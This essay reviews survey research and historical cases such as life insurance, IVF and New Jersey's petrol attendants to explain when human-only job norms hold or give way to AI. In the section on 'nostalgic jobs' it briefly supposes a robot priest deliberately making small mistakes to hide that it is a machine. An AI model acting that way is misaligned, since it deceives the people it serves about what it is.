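Opponents can also reverse the redescription. In Baron and Leshner's study, participants said in 23% of cases that a conflict between two protected values could always be avoided. In the nursery example, the obvious way to avoid it is to raise taxes by $600,000 and hire human carers for all 80 children. Once someone proposes this, the choice is between care and money again. Fiske and Tetlock expect opposition politicians to do this, since they can point out taboo trade-offs without having to make any. The tragic description should last longest where no tax would solve the problem, for instance in a region with no more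 carers to hire at any affordable wage.

It should also help if the machines replace nobody. People with protected values often show omission bias, meaning they judge harm from an action more severely than the same harm from doing nothing. Dismissing carers is an action, while leaving 40 children on a waiting list is an omission. A council that kept its human nursery and opened an AI nursery beside it would avoid dismissing anyone. Tanner and Medin found the reverse, that protected values were associated with a preference for acting. Someone who holds every child's care sacred may feel obliged to open the AI nursery even if carers lose their jobs.

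### Predictions for human-only norms

If the theory is right, human-only norms should be strongest where people see the role as communal and the reason for using a machine is to save money. Roles that people already judge by price, such as driving a delivery van, should have no such protection. Roles that rest on rank or on taking turns should fall in between. For example, if people think of jury service as a turn that every citizen takes, then replacing jurors to save money should bother them less than replacing nursery carers would.

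People will probably abandon the same norm sooner to relieve a shortage than to save money. If two towns install identical systems, one to shorten a long waiting list and the other to reduce a budget deficit, the first will probably face less anger. Surveys about whether AI should look after children will therefore tend to overstate how long the norm will last if they don't specify what would happen otherwise.

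Norms are also likely to be weak against small, unannounced changes. People with protected values tolerate minor violations more than they admit, and Fiske and Tetlock observe that officials who must make taboo trade-offs tend to hide them in obscure committees and vague language. A town could let an AI system cover the last hour of the evening, then leave posts empty as carers retire, without ever voting on what the care is worth. People may still be outraged if somebody publishes the total savings.

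Compensation should backfire when the listener holds the role sacred, the payment is for consent, and the sum is large enough to look like a price. Redundancy pay for the dismissed carers meets none of these conditions because it replaces lost wages, which people already think of in terms of money. A rebate for parents may meet all of them. A non-monetary concession from the council, such as a public apology to the carers or a binding promise that every child will keep a human carer they know, should do more to calm absolutists than any rebate. Rebates win over parents with milder objections, so average support in the town's surveys could rise while the remaining opponents became harder to persuade.

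## Objections that fade as AI improves and objections that do not

Two parents may both oppose an AI nursery, one because a robot might drop a baby and the other because they believe no robot should bring up a baby. The first is a performance objection, and the second is an objection of principle. As long as robots sometimes drop babies, both parents will sign the same petition against the nursery.

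One way to separate the two kinds of objection is to describe a machine that does the job well and see whether people still object. Asking them why they object is less reliable, because many people give several reasons and replace any that someone answers. But the machine test is hard to apply where people disagree about what doing the job well means. Someone who says a machine can't comfort a dying patient may mean that it would choose the wrong words, which engineers could fix, or that comfort has to come from someone who will die too.

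### How many occupations people would protect

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School ran the largest test of this kind for their October 2025 paper, *Performance or Principle*. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant rated 10 occupations drawn at random from a list of 940. Participants first considered current AI, then imagined AI that could "outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at much lower cost (quoted in Downes, Cranefield and Wu, *Drawing the Line*, 2026). Both times, they said whether AI should help workers with the core tasks and whether it should take over those tasks.

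Most people supported automation in 30% of occupations with the AI of 2025, and in 58% with better and cheaper AI. According to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), 94% of respondents favoured augmentation with current AI and nearly 96% with the advanced version.

Friis and Riley also measured repugnance, in the stricter sense used in surveys about AI. Participants responded to statements such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Each occupation's score was the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They classed an occupation as repugnant to automate only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its score lay above the midpoint of 4, and about 12% of occupations met that standard. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* lists occupations at both ends of the scale.

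| Highest repugnance | Score | Lowest repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Much of this is what the theory of taboo trade-offs predicts, since clergy, childcare workers and family therapists work in relationships that most people would call communal. Athletes are probably included because a sport consists of people competing. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* names school psychologists and fraud examiners as jobs where AI is already capable but the public rejects it. The result for fraud examiners is harder to explain, because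 people don't have communal relationships with them. Perhaps people dislike the idea of a machine accusing them, which would make the job more like a judge's. For cashiers and conveyor operators, public acceptance of automation is ahead of the technology.

The occupations in which people resist AI tend to pay more, and they employ disproportionately many White workers and women. Friis and Riley therefore expect this resistance to reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between the sexes. Higher pay is only a tendency, however, and childcare, which has the second-highest resistance score, is badly paid.

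Friis and Riley's figures only partly support their conclusion that resistance in most occupations comes from doubts about performance. Of every 100 occupations, 70 lacked majority support for automation at first, and only 28 of those gained it when people were promised a better and cheaper machine. The other 42 still had no majority, although only about 12 in 100 occupations were repugnant to automate. If those 12 are all among the 42, about 30 remain that most people would not hand over to a superior machine, even though they do not clearly think doing so is wrong.

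The newsletter's examples of jobs about which people stayed ambivalent include nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers. People may doubt that a machine can run a reactor as well as the question assumes. They may believe that a machine can bake that well and still like bread made by a person, which is neither a performance objection nor an objection of principle.

The 12% is also imprecise because each occupation received only about 25 ratings. The confidence intervals must therefore be wide, perhaps 0.7 points on either side. An occupation would then need an average of about 4.7 to count as repugnant. A larger survey would probably move some ambivalent occupations into the repugnant group and others into the permissible one.

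### What people object to

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to find out what makes a use of AI unacceptable. They asked 589 American adults about 100 actions: 80 uses of AI and 20 ways of treating it, such as thanking a chatbot. Each person judged 12 actions, so each action was judged by about 70 people. For each one, participants marked whether it was risky, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it benefited someone or reduced accountability, then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

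| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Creates benefit | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 50% | 62% |
| Robot that cares for children | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 78% | 47% |
| Passenger planes without pilots | 1.94 | 93% | 24% | 58% | 51% |
| Robot that cares for an elderly parent | 2.82 | 68% | 43% | 55% | 43% |
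| Spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 33% | 27% | 73% | 20% |
| AI psychologist as main source of support | 3.14 | 81% | 35% | 42% | 31% |
| Robot that lectures instead of a teacher | 3.72 | 37% | 53% | 58% | 48% |
| Emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 62% | 58% | 20% |

The researchers predicted the acceptability of each of the 100 actions using a model fitted to the other 99. The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. Performance objections are roughly about risk and benefit. Objections about dishonesty and unnaturalness are closer to principle, because a machine does not become less artificial by getting better at its job. Accountability falls in between, since a law could make a person answer for what the machine does.

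The AI uses that people find least acceptable today may not be the last they accept. People find pilotless airliners much less acceptable than AI spiritual guidance, but almost all call the airliners risky, and years of safe flights could change that view. Only a third see a risk in AI spiritual guidance, while nearly three-quarters call it unnatural. This may be why clergy ranked highest in Friis and Riley's survey, which measured the objections people expect to keep.

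The model's weights give a rough estimate of how much acceptability would rise if AI performed better. For the childcare robot, they predict an acceptability of 2.0, close to the actual 1.89. If nobody thought the robot risky, the prediction would rise to 2.9, still well below the neutral point of 4. If everybody also saw a benefit, it would reach 5.2, even if just as many people still called the robot unnatural. The weights come from comparing different uses, so they may not hold when a single use changes. But they suggest that a childcare robot with a perfect safety record would still be unpopular unless people also saw a benefit, as they might during a severe shortage of carers.

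People also distinguish between tasks within a role, so a score for a whole occupation averages over tasks they judge differently. They mildly approve of AI giving emotional support in a crisis but disapprove of an AI psychologist as a person's main source of support, although the conversations might be much the same. Downes and colleagues found similar distinctions when they asked academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI. One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write it, because then the lecture would not be her contribution.

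Another approach is to ask which character traits a job requires. In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much a person needs each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and imagination, to do each job well. They also rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have those traits and how much they feared AI in each job. For each participant and job, the researchers counted the traits on which AI's rated potential met the job's requirement.

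This count explained 40% of the variation in average fear for each job in each country, but only 0.4% of the variation across individual answers. Knowing what people in a country expect of doctors therefore helps to predict how much they will fear AI doctors on average, but knowing what one citizen expects barely helps to predict that citizen's fear. The 40% falls to 15% once the analysis allows for differences between jobs, so it partly reflects that people everywhere fear AI more in some jobs than in others.

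AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20 countries, and people feared them more than the trait count predicted. So doubts about whether a machine can be fair or intelligent enough don't fully explain the fear. The rest might come from an objection in principle, but fear is not a moral judgement, and it might instead reflect how much is at stake.

### General opposition and particular roles

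Friis and Riley found large differences between roles, but *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, appears to find a single moral attitude towards AI as a whole. The researchers first analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that headline writers moralised AI at least as much as vaccines and genetically modified food. The sharpest rise came in the weeks after ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

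They then surveyed Americans about AI-generated art, chatbots, AI companions and legal AI. Most participants did not oppose these uses, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. Another version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports this for art, companions and legal AI, so chatbots seem to have been the exception. One underlying attitude, which the researchers call AI moralisation, best explained a person's answers about all four uses.

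Both findings can be true because De Mello and colleagues compared people with one another, while Friis and Riley compared the average scores of occupations. Suppose Ann gives clergy a repugnance score of 6.9 and file clerks 3.2, while Bob gives them 4.9 and 1.2. Ann scores each occupation two points higher than Bob does, so a single attitude accounts for the whole difference between them. Yet both score clergy 3.7 points higher than file clerks, and their average score for each occupation is almost exactly the one in the Harvard survey.

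Eriksson and colleagues found that differences between the 100 actions accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual judgements, a rough measure of how much the choice of use matters. The rest came from differences between people, individual people's views of particular uses, and noise. De Mello and colleagues asked about only four uses, none as mundane as filing, so they could not have seen much of the variation between roles.

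If both are right, a rise in general hostility to AI would matter most for the occupations in the middle. File clerks would stay well below the midpoint even if every score rose by a point, and clergy are already far above it. But the same rise could move bakers and reactor operators above the midpoint, onto the protected side.

The studies disagree more seriously about whether people's reasons come before their verdict. Eriksson and colleagues assume that people judge a use unacceptable because they notice it is risky or unnatural. De Mello and colleagues think that people have a moral reaction first and then look for reasons to support it. In that case, someone might tick "risky" only because they already oppose AI judges, and the five qualities would predict opposition without causing it.

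To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues compared the people who found a use acceptable with those who did not. The two groups largely agreed on which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed on which were more beneficial (0.20). When the researchers gave both groups' perceptions equal weight, so that a use would not look risky merely because it had more opponents, the share of variation that the qualities predicted fell from 91.4% to 46.6%. The reasons therefore seem to have some influence of their own on people's judgements, but the 91.4% probably includes a good deal of rationalisation, particularly about benefits.

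Objections to AI's performance are hard to take at face value because some people who complain about its mistakes would find another complaint if the mistakes stopped.

### How principles might give way

Objections of principle could still weaken for reasons other than better performance, such as familiarity. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular use of AI tended to find it more acceptable. The typical correlation was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations. Experience may not be the cause, because people who approve of a use are more likely to try it. This is less of a problem for uses by organisations, which people often encounter without choosing to, but the correlation for those uses was also weaker.

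Almost none of the participants had experience with childcare robots, so nobody knows whether experience would soften their objections. The people who object most strongly may also be the last to gain that experience. De Mello and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on AI moralisation later used AI 42% less, in some cases more than a year and a half after the survey.

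People may also come to credit machines with the qualities they now find missing. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. In several of them, some participants read about a fictional system called OmegaAI. When a sudden breakthrough made OmegaAI much more intelligent, they also rated it as more moral, though they had been told nothing about its morals.

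By "more moral", participants might only have meant better informed about what people consider right. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals were. Participants still inferred both moral competence and moral motivation from greater intelligence. In one study, the jump in intelligence raised ratings of moral motivation about twice as much for the AI as for Tom.

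Many AI safety researchers would call it a mistake to infer kindness from intelligence alone. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have defended, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Some philosophers disagree and think that a sufficiently rational agent would recognise moral reasons and act on them.

The objection that a machine can't care about a child, though it sounds like one of principle, will fade as AI improves if people start to take cleverness as a sign of caring, even though nobody will have learned anything about whether machines care. The objection that a child should have human company does not depend on what the machine is like, so it should be a more durable reason to reserve such roles for humans.

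This effect has limits. Participants trusted the more intelligent AI more, but in the studies that compared it with Tom, they did not see it as less dangerous. In one pilot study, people who read optimistic forecasts of AI's intelligence expected it to be more dangerous. The repugnance scores for clergy and childcare workers also suggest that people do not expect their objections to fade, even if AI becomes very advanced.

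### Imagined machines and refusals that cost nothing

People in all these surveys were responding to descriptions of AI. Dong and colleagues showed participants a one-minute video about AI, with examples such as Siri and self-driving cars, and then asked what AI could be like at its full potential. Friis and Riley told participants that the AI outperformed humans. A parent who reads that a robot outperforms human carers may still worry that it will drop the baby. Her objection would be about performance but would look like one of principle, so the survey would overstate how many objections will last.

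The error could also go the other way, with the survey understating people's objections. In the article reprinted by the SUFE Academic Newsletter, Riley points out that people can easily accept automation as a thought experiment but may be less comfortable once it happens and more is at stake. The survey did not ask participants about their own occupations. Wording matters too. Eriksson and colleagues' participants gave "replacing a human worker because an AI performs the job more efficiently" a score of 3.68, slightly on the unacceptable side, although most people in the Harvard survey would let a better and cheaper AI take over 58% of occupations. Perhaps the word "replacing" made Eriksson's participants think of the person who would lose the job.

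Repeating the Harvard survey would be a good way to check whether people react to better AI as they predicted. Participants rated AI with its "current capabilities" as of 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. If they objected to automation because AI didn't perform well enough, support under the same question should now be well above 30%. If support has hardly changed, people's guesses about how they would react to better AI are poor evidence of how they do react.

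Most of the evidence is also American, apart from the 20-country survey and Myers and Everett's mainly British one. Americans may be unusually wary. In Dong and colleagues' data, average fear across the six jobs was above 64 on a 100-point scale in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. In every country, a majority overestimated how afraid their fellow citizens were, though only slightly. Offering people a reward for accuracy, which the researchers did in two countries, did not make their estimates more accurate. A custom that keeps machines out of a role could outlast some of the feeling behind it, because people overestimate how much others mind.

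A stated refusal also costs nothing, since nobody who said that childcare should stay human had to pay the higher bill for it. People can use AI less than they say they want to, or use it for things they say should stay human. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), workers rated how much they wanted AI agents to take over tasks in their own occupations. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in data from around the turn of 2025. Some of these occupations may be small or involve tasks a chatbot could not do, so the workers may have meant what they said. People also already take personal troubles to chatbots, although therapists are among the most protected occupations.

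*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a trial registered in May 2026, should give better evidence on how firm the refusals are. About 1,500 American adults were to consider either AI judges or autonomous weapons, acting either alone or under human oversight. Participants say whether they would accept the AI if it did no better than humans, and then how large an improvement they would need, from 1% to 100%, in performance, equal treatment of different groups, or cost. Anyone who refuses every improvement on every measure counts as a "never-switcher". If the theory of taboo trade-offs is right, more people should reject the AI however much money it saves than reject it however much it improves public safety or equal treatment.

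Chan and Kurtis planned to collect the answers in the second half of May 2026 but do not appear to have published results yet. Their design also tests whether participants will give up money to oppose AI. They set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in the relevant field and let participants change the amount. Participants who leave it unchanged earn a 75-cent bonus, and those who double it earn nothing. But only one randomly chosen participant's decision takes effect, so an opponent who doubles the donation has only about a one in 1,500 chance of losing the 75 cents. Even if many participants doubled it, that would not show how many people would accept higher taxes or longer waits for a trial to keep human judges.

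## Why some moral limits moved and others held

Unlike surveys, history offers cases in which people kept up a refusal for decades, paid for it, and sometimes dropped it.

### Life insurance

Americans in the early nineteenth century would not buy life insurance, according to Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral*. Companies with clean records sold it, and the Pennsylvania House declared in 1811 that it would benefit many citizens. But one critic accused buyers of "turning a very solemn thing into a mere commercial transaction", and religious traditionalists thought a man should trust God to provide for his widow.

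The sociologist Viviana Zelizer, in *Human Values and the Market*, used this history to study how people come to price something they hold sacred. A life insurance policy sets a dollar value on a death in advance, and many Americans rejected that as sacrilege. Life insurance also looked like gambling. In eighteenth-century London, people had bought policies on the lives of strangers and celebrities, and profited if the insured person died soon. Parliament stopped this in 1774 by requiring the buyer to have an interest in the insured person's life, and American courts later applied a similar rule.

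The basic life insurance contract stayed much the same over the century, but people came to see it differently. At first, they saw a man who paid premiums as betting on his own death. Later, they saw him as a responsible father and thought a man who died uninsured had failed his family. Many clergymen, including the celebrity preacher Henry Ward Beecher, endorsed the new view. Princeton Alumni Weekly, summarising Zelizer's book *Morals and Markets*, attributes the change to new attitudes towards death, money, family and personal legacy. City wages probably helped too, because a clerk's salary stopped when he died, whereas a farmer left his widow land.

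Part of the old limit survived. People may insure their own lives for their families but still may not insure a stranger's. In the 1990s, investors began buying policies from dying people on a large scale. The investors stood to gain if a stranger died early, and many people were again revolted.

### In vitro fertilisation

Opinion seems to have changed much faster on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* reports that in a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". In the 1970s the US government suspended funding for IVF research, and Congress considered a ban. Louise Brown, the first child conceived through IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Less than two weeks later, Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults. Kiefer's *The Birth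 of In Vitro Fertilization* (2003) reports that 60% favoured IVF and 28% opposed it, and that 53% said they would use it if they could not have a child otherwise.

Opinion probably changed less than these figures suggest, because the two polls used different questions. Gallup gave people a reason for each answer. They could oppose IVF as "not natural" or favour it because it helped childless couples, so the question itself included a respectable description of IVF. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* also argues that hostile media coverage at the time did not reflect public opinion.

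Some of the opposition to IVF was a performance objection. Before the birth, medical experts had disagreed about whether IVF could produce a normal baby, and the birth of a healthy girl largely settled the question. She also gave the public a particular family to think about. When she was six weeks old, British television showed a documentary about her. Its producer, Peter Williams, wanted to convince viewers that IVF was morally acceptable and to win sympathy for infertile people, as Dow recounts in *Looking into the Test Tube*.

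After that, opinion seems to have moved slowly. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Acceptance of IVF did not extend to everything related to it. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, and supporters of that research cannot point to a baby born from it.

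### Kidney sales and child labour

The ban on selling kidneys has survived similar pressure. The benefit of a transplant is as easy to see as the birth of a baby, the shortage of kidneys has lasted for decades, and in experiments most Americans have supported paying donors. Congress passed the ban in 1984, after a Virginia doctor announced a plan to broker kidneys from living sellers, and offenders face up to five years in prison. Almost every country has a similar law, with Iran the best-known exception.

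Unlike life insurance and IVF, a kidney sale has an identifiable person who may be harmed. A man who insured his life put a price on it to provide for his own family, and the Browns took nothing from anyone by using IVF. A kidney seller is usually poorer than the buyer and can show journalists a scar. The ban on sales also has organised defenders among transplant doctors and international health officials. It is easier to enforce than most bans because a transplant requires a hospital and a surgical team, and any of the staff might reveal the sale. Kidney exchange has given reformers a way to help some patients without challenging the ban.

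Child labour went the other way, from normal to forbidden. In the 1900 census, nearly one in five American children aged 10 to 15 had a job. Reformers hired Lewis Hine to photograph children in mills and mines, so here the identifiable person was a victim. Mill owners resisted, as did many parents who needed the wages. Reformers wanted a federal law partly because any state that acted alone might lose its mills to states that did not. Congress banned goods made by young children from interstate trade in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck down that law and then a tax meant to replace it. Congress did not pass a lasting law until 1938.

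*Human Values and the Market* takes a broader explanation of why limits tighten from the sociologists Émile Durkheim and Georg Simmel. On their account, modern societies came to regard the human being as sacred and so rejected older arrangements, such as slavery, that put a price on people. This fits child labour and kidney sales, but on its own it implies that life insurance should have become less acceptable over the same period, when it in fact became more acceptable. Limits that have tightened can also loosen again. In 2023 Arkansas and Iowa relaxed some of their child labour rules while employers were complaining that they could not find workers.

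### Lift operators

Lift operators are a closer parallel to AI than these cases, none of which involves a machine taking over somebody's job. Operators brought the car level with each floor by hand and opened and closed the doors. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) reports that driverless lifts existed by 1900, but passengers walked in, saw no operator and walked out. The public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with them.

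Fear probably does not explain the whole delay. The Health Care Blog dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. The two accounts are compatible only if the lifts of 1900 were simpler machines, perhaps suited to buildings with little traffic. So for much of that half-century, operators in busy towers may have been doing work that no machine could do.

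Lift operators' power to stop the city eventually counted against them. When they went on strike in New York in 1945, 1.5 million office workers could not get to work and the city lost $100 million in taxes. Building owners demanded a change. The lift industry tried to reassure passengers with recorded instructions, a large red stop button, and advertisements that showed children pressing the buttons. A union president quoted by Realtime 1960s, a website that retells the news of that decade, estimated that the number of operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963. Some young women still refused to board an empty car, and some newer buildings installed television cameras.

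The owners paid the operators and decided whether to keep them. The union had less reason than the operators to fight to the end, because it also represented other building workers. Striking lift operators had founded the union, Local 32B, in 1934. By 1976 few operators were left, but the union had 42,801 members (Reuther Library, *Local 32B Headquarters, 1954*, 2008). Similarly, Freeman (2021), in *Working-Class New York*, found that unions in the city's factories, docks and print shops had some success in protecting their members' jobs but less in keeping such jobs for the next generation.

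Occupations rarely disappear like this. The economist James Bessen examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that only one, the lift operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation, as Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* reports.

### Petrol attendants in New Jersey

In January 1949 Irving Reingold opened a self-service petrol station in Hackensack, New Jersey, and undercut his rivals by four cents a gallon, when a gallon cost about 25 cents. By the end of March, a bill to ban self-service was before the state legislature (Zimmer 2025, *Why doesn't NJ pump gas?*). The bill became law within months, and Reingold sued.

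In *Reingold v. Harper* (1951), the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the state's ban on self-service gasoline as a safety measure, although the judges noted that station operators had sponsored it. A fire-protection engineer had testified that he knew of no serious fire at California's self-service stations. The judges said they could not have upheld a law designed merely to keep prices up, so the operators, whatever their motives, had to defend the ban on safety grounds, which is a performance objection.

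New Jersey is the only state that still bans drivers from pumping their own gas, and the ban's defenders have changed their reasons. In 2015, state Senate president Steve Sweeney called the rule a matter of convenience, not safety, and would not allow a vote on repeal (News 12 New Jersey, *New Jersey Senate president quashes pump-your-own gas bill*, 2015). The station owners' association later dropped 30 years of opposition to self-service because its members could not staff their pumps, but Sweeney again refused a vote (WHYY, *Sweeney clashes with lobbyists on self-service gas pumps in NJ*). More recently, Assembly speaker Craig Coughlin ruled out a vote for as long as he holds the post, warning that "thousands and thousands of jobs" would be lost (Lakewood Alerts, *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push*).

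New Jersey's gas station attendants, who number about 7,000, have powerful allies even though they are barely organised. In *Corporate Greed Comes to Your Local Gas Station*, the New Jersey State AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, joined immigrant and disability groups to defend them, while conceding that few or none belonged to a union.

Voters also supported the rule by 64% to 24% in June 2026, almost exactly as in 2012, according to FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026). FDU Poll advises some caution because this survey used a different sampling method from usual. Many supporters may care more about keeping the service than about the ban. In polling cited by Michigan Public (2022), 73% preferred an attendant, but 54% would accept self-service if stations also kept attendants.

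The rule has also become cheap for drivers. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) cites an estimate that repeal would save them 4.4 cents a gallon. That is less than 2% of the price of a three-dollar gallon, while Reingold's four cents was about a sixth of the price in 1949.

### Why Oregon gave up its rule

Oregon banned self-service gas in 1951. In a later version of the law, Oregon Revised Statutes' *Section 480.315* (2015), legislators listed 17 reasons, including fire, slippery ground, fumes, children left alone in cars and youth unemployment. But the ban always had gaps. According to OPB's *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (2023), drivers could pump their own diesel, and only fire marshals, fewer than three dozen statewide, could enforce the law against a motorist.

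Oregon then allowed more exceptions to its ban on self-service gasoline. Some rural and coastal counties allowed self-service at night from 2015, and the sparsely populated east later allowed it at all hours. From 2020 the state suspended the ban every summer because of heat waves and wildfires. By 2021, 60% of Oregonians polled favoured self-service, according to The Chronicle's *Self-serve gasoline is now legal across Oregon*. Station owners struggled to hire. One told legislators he offered insurance, paid leave and retirement benefits and still could not fill his posts, according to Newsday (2023). The legislature repealed the ban in 2023, by 47 votes to 10 in the House and 16 to 9 in the Senate.

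When Oregon repealed its ban on self-service fuel, it kept a role for attendants. Under *ORS 480.332*, a station may not have more self-service pumps than attended ones and must charge the same price at both, so drivers save no money by pumping their own fuel. But a station has to designate only one person to serve customers, and the governor worried that some would not provide enough staff. VanderHart (2023) reported in *An Oregon union wants to end self-serve fuel, months after it began* that a union representing nearly 800 fuel-station workers had announced a ballot measure to bring back the ban. The measure did not reach the 2024 ballot.

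Both states had labour shortages and unions that opposed repeal. But many Oregon drivers had already pumped their own fuel under the state's exceptions, and no presiding officer there blocked the final vote. Two states are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

### Conditions for persistence and erosion

The cases suggest seven conditions that affect how long a human-only norm lasts.

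| Condition | Prediction | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible benefit to identifiable people | Opposition falls once the public sees particular people whom the machine has helped, and nobody it has hurt | Surveys that ask the same question before and after such a case find no fall |
| Private use that is hard to police | A ban on something people can do at home, unseen, barely reduces it | Use falls by half after such a ban and stays down |
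| A respectable redescription | Opposition weakens once authorities whom the opponents trust describe the use as a duty or a kindness | Ten years after the endorsement, their followers object as much as before |
| Organised defenders | A role lasts longer where a group that wants to keep it can block repeal | States with such a group open the role as soon as states without one |
| A shortage of willing humans | Places that cannot fill the role open it to machines first | Places with the most vacancies open it no sooner than others |
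| Competition from places without the norm | Norms weaken sooner for work that can move elsewhere | Norms last just as long for work that can move as for work that cannot |
| A human who is part of what the role is | People keep the role human however well machines perform | Most people who know a machine filled the role accept it as the same thing |

No single condition determines whether a moral limit holds. Kidney patients are identifiable and short of donors, yet the ban on buying and selling kidneys has held. Gas stations in New Jersey closed pumps because they lacked staff, but the state still required attendants to pump the gas. A shortage may first lead people to try remedies that respect the norm, such as kidney exchange, and lead to repeal only when no other remedies are left.

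The best-supported explanation for why a limit held is that it had organised defenders who could block a decision. New Jersey's legislative leaders could do so by refusing to hold a vote. New York's lift operators could strike, but a strike gave owners one more reason to replace them.

Competition mattered for child labour because a mill could move to another state. It has put little pressure on New Jersey's rule that attendants pump petrol, since a driver who needs petrol there has to buy it there. Even with attendants, fuel has been cheaper in New Jersey than in New York and Pennsylvania, and drivers from both states cross the border to fill up.

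Two conditions rest mainly on other evidence. The case for private use comes more from the illegal drug trade, where bystanders rarely report buyers, than from these histories. The last condition, that the human is part of the role's purpose, did not hold for lift operators or petrol attendants, since passengers wanted to reach their floor and drivers wanted a full tank. Some liked the company or the service, but that was not enough to keep lift operators in work. This condition therefore depends on reasoning about roles such as parent and athlete, where machines have not yet provided a comparable test.

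### How much a few cases can prove

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. There are only seven cases here, even with New Jersey and Oregon counted separately, so many other lists of conditions would fit them equally well. It is also easy to find a condition that fits a case when one already knows the outcome.

The choice of cases is biased too. Life insurance and IVF are famous because opinion seems to have reversed, while historians have less reason to write about revulsion that lasted. People who retell these stories may also have a stake in them, since a story in which horror always gives way to acceptance is useful to anyone selling the next technology. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that the first response to Louise Brown was joy, and accuses some people of rewriting that history in the face of public opposition to cloning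 and "designer babies".

Life insurance took decades to become respectable, whereas AI systems improve within months. Faster progress should make objections about performance fail sooner, and IVF suggests that opinion can shift quickly once people see a good result. But faster progress won't necessarily speed up the other changes. The safety case against self-service petrol collapsed long ago, yet better pumps have not led New Jersey's leaders to hold a vote. The clergy, judges or doctors whom opponents trust may also take years to accept a new description of what a machine does, however good the machine is.

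One counterexample is still enough to refute a general rule. Restrictions on child labour show that moral limits can tighten as well as loosen, and New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol shows that a reserved role can outlast its original justification. The seven conditions are hypotheses, and AI allows a fairer test of them than history does. Researchers could score today's human-only norms on each condition, publish the scores, and then see which norms give way first.

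## Why people pay for human work that machines can match

A role can stay human even if no law requires it and nobody objects to a machine doing it, as long as enough customers pay for a person. Susskind calls this a limit of preference. Unlike a moral limit, it doesn't imply that other people should make the same choice.

Whether people demand human work on moral grounds or only prefer it affects how many jobs survive. A moral demand that has become law can keep a role human even if most people who use the service would accept a machine. A preference protects only as many jobs as buyers will pay for, and any buyer can drop it on their own.

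### Nostalgic jobs

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call a job "nostalgic" if employers hire people for it merely because they are human, although machines could do the work better and for less. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. These mix preference with moral demand, since worshippers can choose their priest but defendants can't choose their judge. The difference hardly matters for their question, which is whether such jobs could keep wages up.

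They think nostalgic jobs can last only if people can tell a human from a machine. A robot priest that understood people better than any human priest could play the part perfectly, or make small mistakes on purpose to avoid suspicion. People must also keep preferring the human when the machine has an equal or better record, but insisting on a human judge who is less accurate and less humane may come to seem "brutish". Finally, people need enough income, from wages or capital, to pay for one another's services.

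Even if all this holds, there may be too few such jobs. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which a worker switches on the machines each morning and they do everything else. That worker is essential, but there is so little demand for other workers that the going wage falls below what a person needs to live on.

### From cheap goods to human services

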